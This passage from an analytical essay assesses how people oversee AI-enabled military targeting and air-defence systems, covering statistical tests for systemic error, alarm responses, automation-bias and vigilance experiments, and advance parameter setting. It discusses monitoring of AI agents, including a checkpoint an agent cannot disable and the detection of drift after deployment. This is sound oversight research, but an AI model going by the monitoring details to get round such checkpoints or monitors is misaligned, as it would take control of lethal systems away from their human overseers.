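In the slow campaign, the better test saves nearly five months but still takes 237 days. The seasons, the enemy's equipment and the software can all change in that time, so the result may no longer apply to the system in use. In the fast campaign, a better test hardly helps because nearly all the harm happens while the assessments are pending. Faster assessments would help more, as would a cap on how many strikes the system may make before the first results come back.

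The calculation also assumes that assessors recognise every false engagement. If they recognise only half, perhaps because they record unidentified dead as fighters, they will see the rate rise from 2.5 to 5 percent. The fixed test then needs about 310 assessments, or 1,550 strikes. Staff also have to choose the strikes at random. If they assess only those that draw complaints, the measured rate will depend partly on how easily people can complain.

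Breaking the data down by sector can speed up detection considerably. If the whole increase comes from one sector that accounts for a tenth of the engagements, the error rate there must have jumped from 5 to 55 percent. A sequential test designed to detect that jump would raise an alarm after two false engagements in a row. The watch officer found the geese over the lake in much the same way. But if staff run a separate test for each of ten sectors, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 percent. The digital health proposal recommends statistical corrections for running many monitors at once.

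None of these tests can prevent a single irreversible error. A strike on a hospital would add 0.693 to Wald's score, and the test would continue. If the overall error rate was still 5 percent, a result of no change might be correct. Preventing such a strike requires limits on targets and expected civilian harm, or a check on the individual engagement, before the strike happens. For AI agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends sending actions through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable and that can block prohibited actions. This checkpoint is also a form of monitoring, but it examines one action at a time, as individual approval does.

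### Why the errors look strange

People anticipate other people's mistakes partly from experience. They know that a tired soldier is more likely to misidentify a distant shape at dusk than a school bus at noon. Machine-learning errors don't reliably follow that order of difficulty. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain why by comparing a model to a curve fitted to scattered points. The curve is accurate where the training examples lie close together, but it can be very inaccurate where there are few or none. The model still produces an answer there, often with no indication of uncertainty.

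In one example, a language model was told about a surgeon who is described as a boy's father and says, "he is my son!" When asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model answered that the surgeon was his mother. The mistake is absurd to a person but makes sense statistically, because the model's training data contained many versions of a well-known riddle with that answer.

An officer who checks only the cases that look difficult to her will therefore miss some of the system's worst errors, which is another reason to assess engagements at random. The errors may also cluster, because a model tends to repeat a mistake when a similar object appears. Ten mistakes about one flock of geese provide less information than ten unrelated mistakes, so the sample sizes above are probably too small and the false-alarm rates are probably underestimates.

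Stadelmann and colleagues also show how small error rates can add up. A visual inspection program that was right about 95 percent of images had to examine up to 30 images of each item. If the errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on 78.5 percent of items with 30 images. They conclude that people need to stay actively involved in decisions, which goes further than Santoro's monitoring. Their argument supports active involvement in irreversible attacks, but it doesn't establish that the people involved would catch the errors.

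### Monitoring deployed systems in practice

Even in civilian use, there is little evidence that monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a method or tool. Only nine of those tested it in live operation, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. No source covered a whole system from incoming data to final use. Shops and banks also learn the outcome of most decisions far sooner than an air force does.

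Military research still mostly addresses what monitoring would require. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices to see whether they suit AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and retain information between tasks. An agent that has retained information from a mission is no longer quite the system that testers approved. Before staff can recognise drift, they have to run the agent many times on the same task to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. Even then, a change may be ambiguous. An agent that reorders a commander's priorities may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent, and the output can look the same in either case.

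In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found that the rules support continued monitoring but set no clear triggers for declaring drift, retraining the model or reauthorising it. Only one analyst coded the documents, and the study didn't examine how real programs make these decisions.

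Understaffing and poor communications make systemic failure harder to detect. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions, GAO finds*). *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises US forces to expect poor or no connectivity in most future operations. A watch officer can't monitor a drone that sends no data, so any protection against systemic failure has to be on board the drone.

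### After an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. *Physical AI* (2026) defines lead time as the interval between an alarm and the failure it warns of. If the lead time is 20 seconds and the watch officer needs a minute to reach the commander, the alarm comes too late for the commander to act. For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the assumption at stake, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person in charge. At the base, a rule might require the watch officer to switch a sector to individual approval within a minute if cameras contradict a third of the hostile labels from that sector within an hour.

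Without such a rule, people can easily fail to act on an alarm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists cases where nobody has written down a response or the warning reaches the wrong team. The monitor may also fail. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes building-control systems whose monitoring logs silently stopped after software updates. The base could guard against this by feeding in a fake track every hour and checking that the alarm goes off.

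The base could divide authority so that junior people can make the system more cautious at once, while only senior people can relax it again:

| Response | Who may order it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict one sector | Watch officer, immediately | An operator approves each engagement there |
| Pause all automatic firing | Operator or watch officer, immediately, with a report to the commander | Operators approve every engagement |
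| Shut the system down | Base commander, or anyone present if people are in immediate danger | Separately controlled guns and jammers, and shelters |
| Withdraw the model from every base | The authority that accepted it for use | An earlier version that has passed its tests |

Stopping a defence during an attack can kill people too. Suppose twelve hostile drones will arrive in the next hour. If the faulty system keeps firing automatically, one drone gets through and the system makes two false engagements. If a person must approve each strike, there are no false engagements but five drones get through. If the system is off, ten get through. Compared with automatic firing, requiring approval prevents two false engagements but lets four more drones through, which is worthwhile only if a false engagement is more than twice as harmful as a drone that gets through. A complete shutdown lets nine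 more through, so a false engagement would have to be more than 4.5 times as harmful.

The alarm may also be false. If one test in ten takes place during a real fault, the error probabilities above imply that only 64 percent of alarms are genuine. If a sound system would make no false engagements in that hour, the ratios rise to about 3.1 and 7. On a quiet day, by contrast, a pause does little harm. An enemy who learns what triggers a shutdown could also provoke one just before attacking, which is a good reason to restrict one sector before stopping everything.

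Officers who suspect a systemic fault in the list of suspicious buildings, by contrast, should normally stop using the list until they have found the cause, because aircraft can usually wait.

### Returning the system to use

Before a system returns to automatic firing, staff need to save the logs, the settings and the exact model version, even if the warning disappeared after a restart. Lugo and Davis warn that without linked records of its data, model and software, a program may be unable to tell an ordinary bug from poisoned data, or to go back to a version known to work.

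Richard and colleagues describe two ways to look for the cause of a failure. Engineers can record everything the system received and replay the incident under controlled changes. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved system and give it samples of live data. If the copy behaves differently from the system in the field, something has changed since approval. If both make the same mistake, the fault may have been there all along.

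After a repair, the system can run in shadow mode, where it proposes engagements but can't fire. Requiring 60 correct proposals in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, but a system with a true rate of exactly 5 percent would pass less than one time in twenty. A fairer test, using about 183 assessed proposals, would give a system that still errs 10 percent of the time a 5 percent chance of passing, and a system back at a 5 percent error rate an 80 percent chance. At 16 hostile labels a day, that test takes eleven or twelve days if cameras or patrols can establish what each object was. The commander can then restore automatic firing one sector at a time, starting where a mistake would do the least harm.

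## Experiments on people who approve single recommendations

When the watch officer pauses automatic firing, operators have to approve each engagement. Requiring approval makes the base safer only if operators catch the software's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct proposals. Santoro's argument holds only if people are bad at this, at least under time pressure. Researchers have tested this ability mostly in students, cadets and members of the public, and the results depend heavily on whether participants could check the machine's advice against other information.

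A reviewer can err by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion).

### Redirecting a missile on paper

Some early military work concerned a planned Tomahawk cruise missile that US Navy operators could redirect in flight. Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, asked 64 engineering students to choose a missile for a newly discovered target. A printed grid showed the missiles that could reach the target and the time left to redirect each one. In one of their two trials, the grid also ranked the missiles. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because it left out intelligence that they had but the algorithm couldn't use.

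The rankings made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those with a correct one, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about twice in 100 experiments. The extra intelligence may have caused some of the gap by making the problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain still removed the rankings from their next design, in which the computer would find the missiles that could reach the target and a person would choose among them.

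They also cite an experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues put people in the role of a missile strike planner. When hurried, participants used the automation significantly more often but didn't significantly change how they solved the problem. This partly supports Santoro, since using a tool more often isn't the same as accepting its mistakes.

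### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

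The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training. They assigned the eight resulting combinations at random. In a ninth condition, respondents got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. They conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it sensibly.

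That curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't measure automation bias directly. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A smaller but more convincing result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changed answers that were corrections rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

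### The West Point study

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

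To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
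| Estimated chance of following wrong advice (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. It shows that cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, less than half as often as the public. The percentages above it appear to be shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those where the advice was right.

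Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had finished its training and 4.6 percent when it hadn't, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high without explaining the difference, but cadets changed their answers less often in both versions.)

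A practice score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing when there are only two possible answers, and a person who is guessing has good reason to follow a tested algorithm. Part of the gap may therefore reflect skill at recognising aircraft, although adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap.

It is also unclear what protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge they can't prove it. In their statistical model, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the comparison group in other ways. More were men, and more had studied science or engineering. They also took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become much more common.

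The result on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. But only about half of the advice was correct, so for that figure to be right, roughly nine in ten people who received correct advice would have had to reject it. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. The number of rounds supports this reading, because it is close to the expected total for all easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not the adviser disagreed with the person. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

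A reviewer's value depends on how much more often they reject false proposals than true ones, and readers can't calculate this from the published counts. Participants in the experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator at the air base sees the software's label first, which may make its mistakes harder to notice. The experiment also didn't test whether people spot a threat that the machine doesn't flag.

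### A robot's advice to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people almost nothing to check a robot's advice against. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and participants, who could take as long as they liked, answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

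The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Nobody was rushing them, so haste can't explain this. Extra time was of little use because they had no further information to consider. This fits Santoro's premise that operators know no more than the system does, but also suggests that giving operators something to check would help.

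Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. On average, they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which would have been a reasonable assumption about most machines used in experiments. Participants also kept some of their own judgment, since those who had been right at first were less likely to defer.

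In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues tested whether people resist advice better once they know the adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

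After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human changed their answer. The assistant then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen returned to their original choice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment did not test whether cadets catch errors, and some may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. But approving a strike often involves accepting some harm to civilians, and a short recommendation seems to have swayed about half of these cadets on that question.

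Kahn and colleagues also cite research by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment in the US military. It suggests that some military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. These attitudes don't show how many wrong recommendations the same people would approve.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Civilian experiments are far more common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as someone approving single strikes does.

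Differences are given in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared on one scale. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

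In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People alone scored 55 percent on the reviews and 81 percent on the birds. People working with the AI scored 69 percent on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90 percent on the birds, which was better than either alone.

With the hotel reviews, people would have scored 73 percent by always accepting the AI's answer. They scored four points lower because they overruled it too often when it was right. In the study by Holbrook and colleagues, people made the opposite mistake and trusted a useless adviser. With the birds, people knew enough to tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. An operator may know enough to do the same when looking at geese on a camera, but probably not when looking at a distant radar track.

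*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update dated 26 October 2026, found the same pattern for generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data may contain errors. But the studies hardly overlap with the earlier set, which makes the agreement between the two more persuasive.

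The results varied widely, and some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's older model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper links success to getting useful answers from the AI, checking them for errors and relying on them to the right degree. An operator who can only approve or reject a recommendation can do little of this.

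### What helps a reviewer

Human judgment seems to help most when it is independent of the machine's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines. Groups that combined doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Approving a machine's diagnosis is different, since a doctor who has already seen it may no longer judge independently.

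Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, and cite a meal-planning experiment in which prompts to think analytically reduced overtrust. The officer with the list of twenty buildings could do this by assessing each building before seeing its rank, but an operator with six seconds per object probably couldn't.

Feedback may help as well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range includes no benefit.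 None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

If feedback does matter, air defence has an advantage over distant bombing, because its operators can learn of their mistakes much sooner.

How the screen presents a recommendation also matters. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing how certain the AI was helped people decide when to rely on it, but they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. The 2024 review found no significant average benefit from showing confidence. Wording may matter too. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets together with a software agent and distrusted it most when it told them what it "thinks" a target is. They distrusted it less when it reported that it had "marked" the target, although wording that sounds more settled is a poor reason to trust the agent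 more.

Training alone may not prevent automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### From the experiments to combat

The military and simulated-combat experiments differ in the three conditions that matter most to Santoro's argument:

| Experiment | Time available | Independent information | Stakes |
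|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | Researchers timed each decision but report no limit | Intelligence that contradicted the wrong rankings | A missile on paper |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft | Visible features and a guide in the easier rounds | A survey answer |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No limit after the images had gone | Memory of a brief image | Simulated killing, with a reminder that children could die |
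| Tossell and colleagues | No limit reported | None about the facts; only personal values | Millions of imaginary deaths |

The cadets, who had a guide to consult but only seven or ten seconds to decide, resisted bad advice far better than the drone participants, who had unlimited time but relied on a fading memory. Access to independent information is a plausible explanation, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and ways of counting errors. None of them varied time and information separately in the same military task, and an experiment that did so would best test Santoro's premises.

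The effect of stakes is just as uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more wary of algorithms as decisions grow more serious. Yet Holbrook and colleagues found very high rates of deference in a much grimmer scenario. Their participants were more reluctant to abandon a judgment that the target was civilian, so the thought of killing had some influence.

A survey can show whether a person notices that a tail has the wrong shape, but it can't reproduce the fear of being hit after rejecting a real threat, a night without sleep, or the knowledge that a real person will die. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military threat detection. West Point cadets have military training, but spending a median of 12 minutes on a questionnaire is very different from working a long shift at a console.

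Operators also work under commanders who may demand faster approvals, and in units that may come to expect them to justify each rejection. Some disputed reports from Gaza describe officers having only seconds for each target, a pressure that these experiments didn't include. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures requiring more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual operator is biased.

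The machine also fails unrealistically often in these experiments. Advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong about half the time. If the air base labels 16 objects hostile a day and 5 percent of those labels are false, its operators will see a false one about every 30 hours. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator might therefore do well in a survey where the advice is often wrong, yet miss a single false proposal after a day of correct ones. The base could measure this during exercises by adding known false proposals to the operators' queue at roughly the real system's error rate.

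## Experiments on people who monitor systems or instruct them in advance

Santoro proposes replacing individual approval with preset parameters and monitoring. This is an improvement only if people set parameters and monitor systems better than they review recommendations. Psychologists have studied how well people monitor since the Second World War, and their results are discouraging for any plan that relies on a person watching a screen for rare events.

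### Looking for submarines

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, using radar to search for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His practical aim was to find the best length for a radar operator's shift, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

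In Mackworth's "Clock Test," people watched a six-inch pointer move in steps and reported the rare occasions when it took a double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews. Experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At least half of the decline usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

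American soldiers became slower at spotting targets during a three-hour simulation of sentry duty, in which they stood in a foxhole, watched for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and fired a rifle simulator at them. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Lack of sleep also impaired detection in a simulated radar task, where people detected every target after 6 hours awake but only 70 percent after 66 hours.

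The watch officer at the invented air base has to follow several sectors rather than one pointer, and experiments on monitoring several sources have had mixed results. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, people followed 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. People also look mostly where they expect something to happen, so after finding the geese over the lake, the officer may watch the lake too closely and overlook a fault above the runway.

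### Why rare faults are hard to notice

People detect a larger share of signals when signals are common. This is partly reasonable, because the threshold rule for the gun also applies to the person watching it. If faults are rare, an hour of unusual activity is more likely to be a harmless coincidence, so the officer should require stronger evidence before reporting it.

Suppose she can tell a faulty hour from a normal one about as well as the van sensor told hostile vans from harmless ones, with averages two standard deviations apart. If one hour in ten is faulty, and she treats a false alarm and a missed fault as equally bad, she catches 46 percent of the faults at her best threshold. If one hour in a hundred is faulty, she catches only 10 percent, even though her ability to tell the hours apart is unchanged.

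A commander can change a monitor's threshold for reporting faults by telling her how much a missed fault matters. If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then at her best threshold she catches 44 percent of faults even when they occur in only one hour in a hundred, but nearly four in five of her reports will be false. If the commander complains about the false reports, the monitor will soon learn to stop making them.

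People may miss more signals as a watch goes on because they adopt a stricter threshold for reporting them, because they become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they let their attention wander for a while. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces 75 years of disagreement about which explanation is right. Much of the research up to the 1970s favoured the stricter threshold. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that people's ability to tell signals from everything else usually declined as well. Researchers have since questioned that result, partly because people in many of these experiments raised so few false alarms that the explanations are hard to separate.

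The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Telling the officer the consequences of missing a fault might correct a threshold that is too strict, but it won't help if she is daydreaming.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

A watch officer also has to doubt a system that is nearly always right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people do this. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

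The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what the routine had missed. But when participants had nothing else to do, they detected the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

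That last result is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's, since the people watching the pointer had nothing else to do either. The type of signal may explain the difference. A double step is over in an instant, but Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection doesn't decline when signals stay visible. If a malfunction remained on the dial, someone who was distracted when it appeared could still notice it later.

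The best argument for monitoring over approval is that a monitor may get a second chance to catch an error. An operator who approves a wrong attack can't take it back, but a fault in the classifier may last for hours, so an officer who misses it at 2:00 can still notice it at 2:20. The base could make this easier by keeping each doubtful engagement on a list until somebody has dealt with it. However, the system may keep attacking the wrong targets during those twenty minutes, which at 500 strikes a day means about seven more strikes.

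The experiment also suggests keeping the watch officer free of other work. The operator with a veto is in a worse position, much like that of the participants who also had to fly the aircraft. The commander shouldn't count on the veto if that operator must also talk to pilots, reload the gun and answer the telephone.

### Keeping a monitor alert

According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in people's detection, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes helped markedly. Whiffs of peppermint also improved detection, although people found the task no less tiring.

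Practice can help people detect familiar faults. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised for several hundred trials until they recognised the signals automatically. Their performance then held steady through the whole watch. An officer could practise recognising a frozen radar picture in this way, but not a fault that nobody has thought of.

Extra mental work has less predictable effects. A slightly more demanding task can prevent the decline, but an even harder one brings it back. The effect also depends on whether the extra work is part of the monitoring or competes with it, as flying the aircraft did.

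Deliberate test faults look promising because real ones are rare. If the base has one systemic fault every six months and six officers share the watches equally, each officer will be on duty at the start of one about every three years. One simulated fault per watch would give them far more experience. The base could also tell them whether they had been right, which is the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's participants. People who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. These laboratory findings support the idea, but they concern simple signals, and officers might learn to recognise the tests instead of the faults.

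An automatic alarm, such as a control chart, isn't subject to fatigue, but it changes the officer's job: she now has to decide whether to believe each warning that the system is failing. That decision is a form of individual approval, and automation bias can affect it too. After several false alarms, she may instead start ignoring the warnings.

A person who monitors a system has some advantages over an operator who approves attacks. She can usually take longer, consult the records and telephone another base, but she loses most of these advantages during an attack.

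### Instructing a machine beforehand

Setting parameters in advance avoids the problem of staying alert, because commanders can do it when they are rested and have time to think. However, they have to predict what they will want, and the software has to carry out what they meant.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with seven health professionals in a simulated hospital in the Netherlands. In the scenario, a pandemic had brought in more patients than the hospital could treat, and each patient had to go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The professionals first decided alone, then with advice from software, and then alongside software that decided for some of the patients itself. Finally, the software made every decision according to preferences the professionals had stated beforehand.

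The software gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. It then added 0.25 for each stated preference about age, sex, profession and family that the patient matched, and subtracted 0.25 for each that the patient didn't. Patients with 2.5 points or more qualified for intensive care. If a professional had stated all four preferences, a patient with average symptoms could qualify by matching three of them, while a severely ill patient who matched none would go to a ward, a result few people would foresee when filling in a questionnaire.

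None of the professionals felt that stating preferences gave them control, although some noticed that the software was following them. Six of the seven liked this arrangement least, and the seventh would have accepted it only with the power to overrule the software. The arrangement also made them feel least responsible for the patients. This is a problem for any military that relies on presets, because commanders who don't feel responsible for what a system does may take less care over its settings.

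Feeling in control is poor evidence that a person controls the decision. Participants felt most in control when the software only advised them, but many changed their decision when its advice differed from their first opinion. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best," although the advice came from the answers of ten people who were not medical experts. A related thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, describes people who took advice from biased triage software and failed to correct for the bias.

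Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, with 21 people from outside medicine. Everyone first worked alone, then tried the three arrangements in random order. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines.

| | Software advises | People and software divide the patients | Software follows earlier instructions |
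|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' sense of control | High | Some | None |
| Professionals' sense of responsibility, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.16 | Lowest, by their own account |
| Lay participants' compliance with guidelines | Better than alone | Best | Not significantly different from alone |
| Simulated patients who survived | More than with instructions | More than with instructions | Fewer than in either other arrangement |

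Unlike the professionals, the lay participants did not report significantly different levels of control, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. They found the moral burden lighter when the software decided everything, though that is not clearly better for the patients.

The results with earlier instructions may have been weaker because many participants learned to look ahead and the software couldn't adapt to this change of plan. For example, participants might break the guidelines by sending a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to a ward, to save an intensive-care bed for a sicker patient. This improved compliance over the whole group of patients. A commander who expects a second wave of drones might save ammunition in the same way, but a threshold applied to each object separately can't express that plan. Engineers could write software that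 holds beds or ammunition in reserve, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this particular software than against advance instruction in general.

A more basic problem is that the participants' stated preferences had no measurable relation to their decisions. Even the software that used those preferences scored close to zero on the researchers' measure of agreement with the preferences. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire was unsuitable. If so, the choice of questions matters a great deal, and an armed force would have to check that its settings capture what commanders want. It could show a commander twenty recorded cases, ask what the system should do in each, and compare the answers with what the chosen settings would produce.

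*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* describes another experiment in which people also preferred to delegate less. Seventy-two participants fought simulated fires with software that could make a decision itself or pass it to them. They agreed more with the less autonomous version and trusted it more on moral questions. Meaningful human control was also higher with that version.

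Delegation interfaces let operators instruct software in advance and still intervene while it runs. In a "playbook" interface, an operator in charge of several vehicles picks a named plan, as a coach calls a play, and sets its goal and limits. At the air base, an operator might order four drones to search the lake shore for twenty minutes without crossing the runway. The software would assign the routes, and the operator could change or cancel the plan while it ran. The professionals in the triage experiment could do neither once the software had started, so their discomfort is weak evidence of how they would feel with a playbook.

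### A simulated team

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated the person as well as the machine. Their invented team spends an hour planning a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, where the attack could also cut hospital data links. Six quantities, including trust, workload and the AI's authority, change according to equations. The AI gains authority at this rate:

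0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools set the starting values at 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, so the AI's authority initially rose at a rate of 0.18. Later in the run, trust collapsed and the AI lost its authority. The score weighing military advantage against civilian harm was positive for only 44 percent of the period. On that basis, the team would have to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

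No people took part in the simulation, and a simulation only shows what its assumptions imply. Maathuis and Cools present the AI's loss of authority under uncertainty as a strength of the model, but they wrote that behaviour into the equation. They also made military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, which comes close to assuming the point in dispute. One equation seems to have the wrong sign, because as printed it makes a person's workload grow more slowly when that person does more of the work by hand.

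The 44 percent is therefore not evidence about real teams. The model does give a reason to test with real people whether trust in a system can collapse faster than its supervisors can withdraw authority in an orderly way.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares approval, monitoring and parameter setting in the same military task. Van den Bosch and colleagues come closest, but their participants could not stop the software after instructing it. Santoro proposes combining preset parameters with monitoring, so a fair test would have to include both.

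Researchers could run this experiment with air defence crews in a simulator. Every crew would face the same recorded raids with the same software. In half of the runs, a commander would study a briefing and choose the settings, and in the other half the crew would use the engineers' defaults. Some operators would approve each engagement, some would monitor the system with the power to restrict it, and some would leave it alone. Some would have six seconds per object and others a minute, and some would have a camera or a telephone line that gave them information the software lacked. The software would make occasional isolated errors in every run, and in some runs it would also develop a systemic fault.

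The researchers would need to record:

- false engagements and missed threats, weighted by a cost ratio that the commander had stated before the run
- correct engagements that the operator blocked
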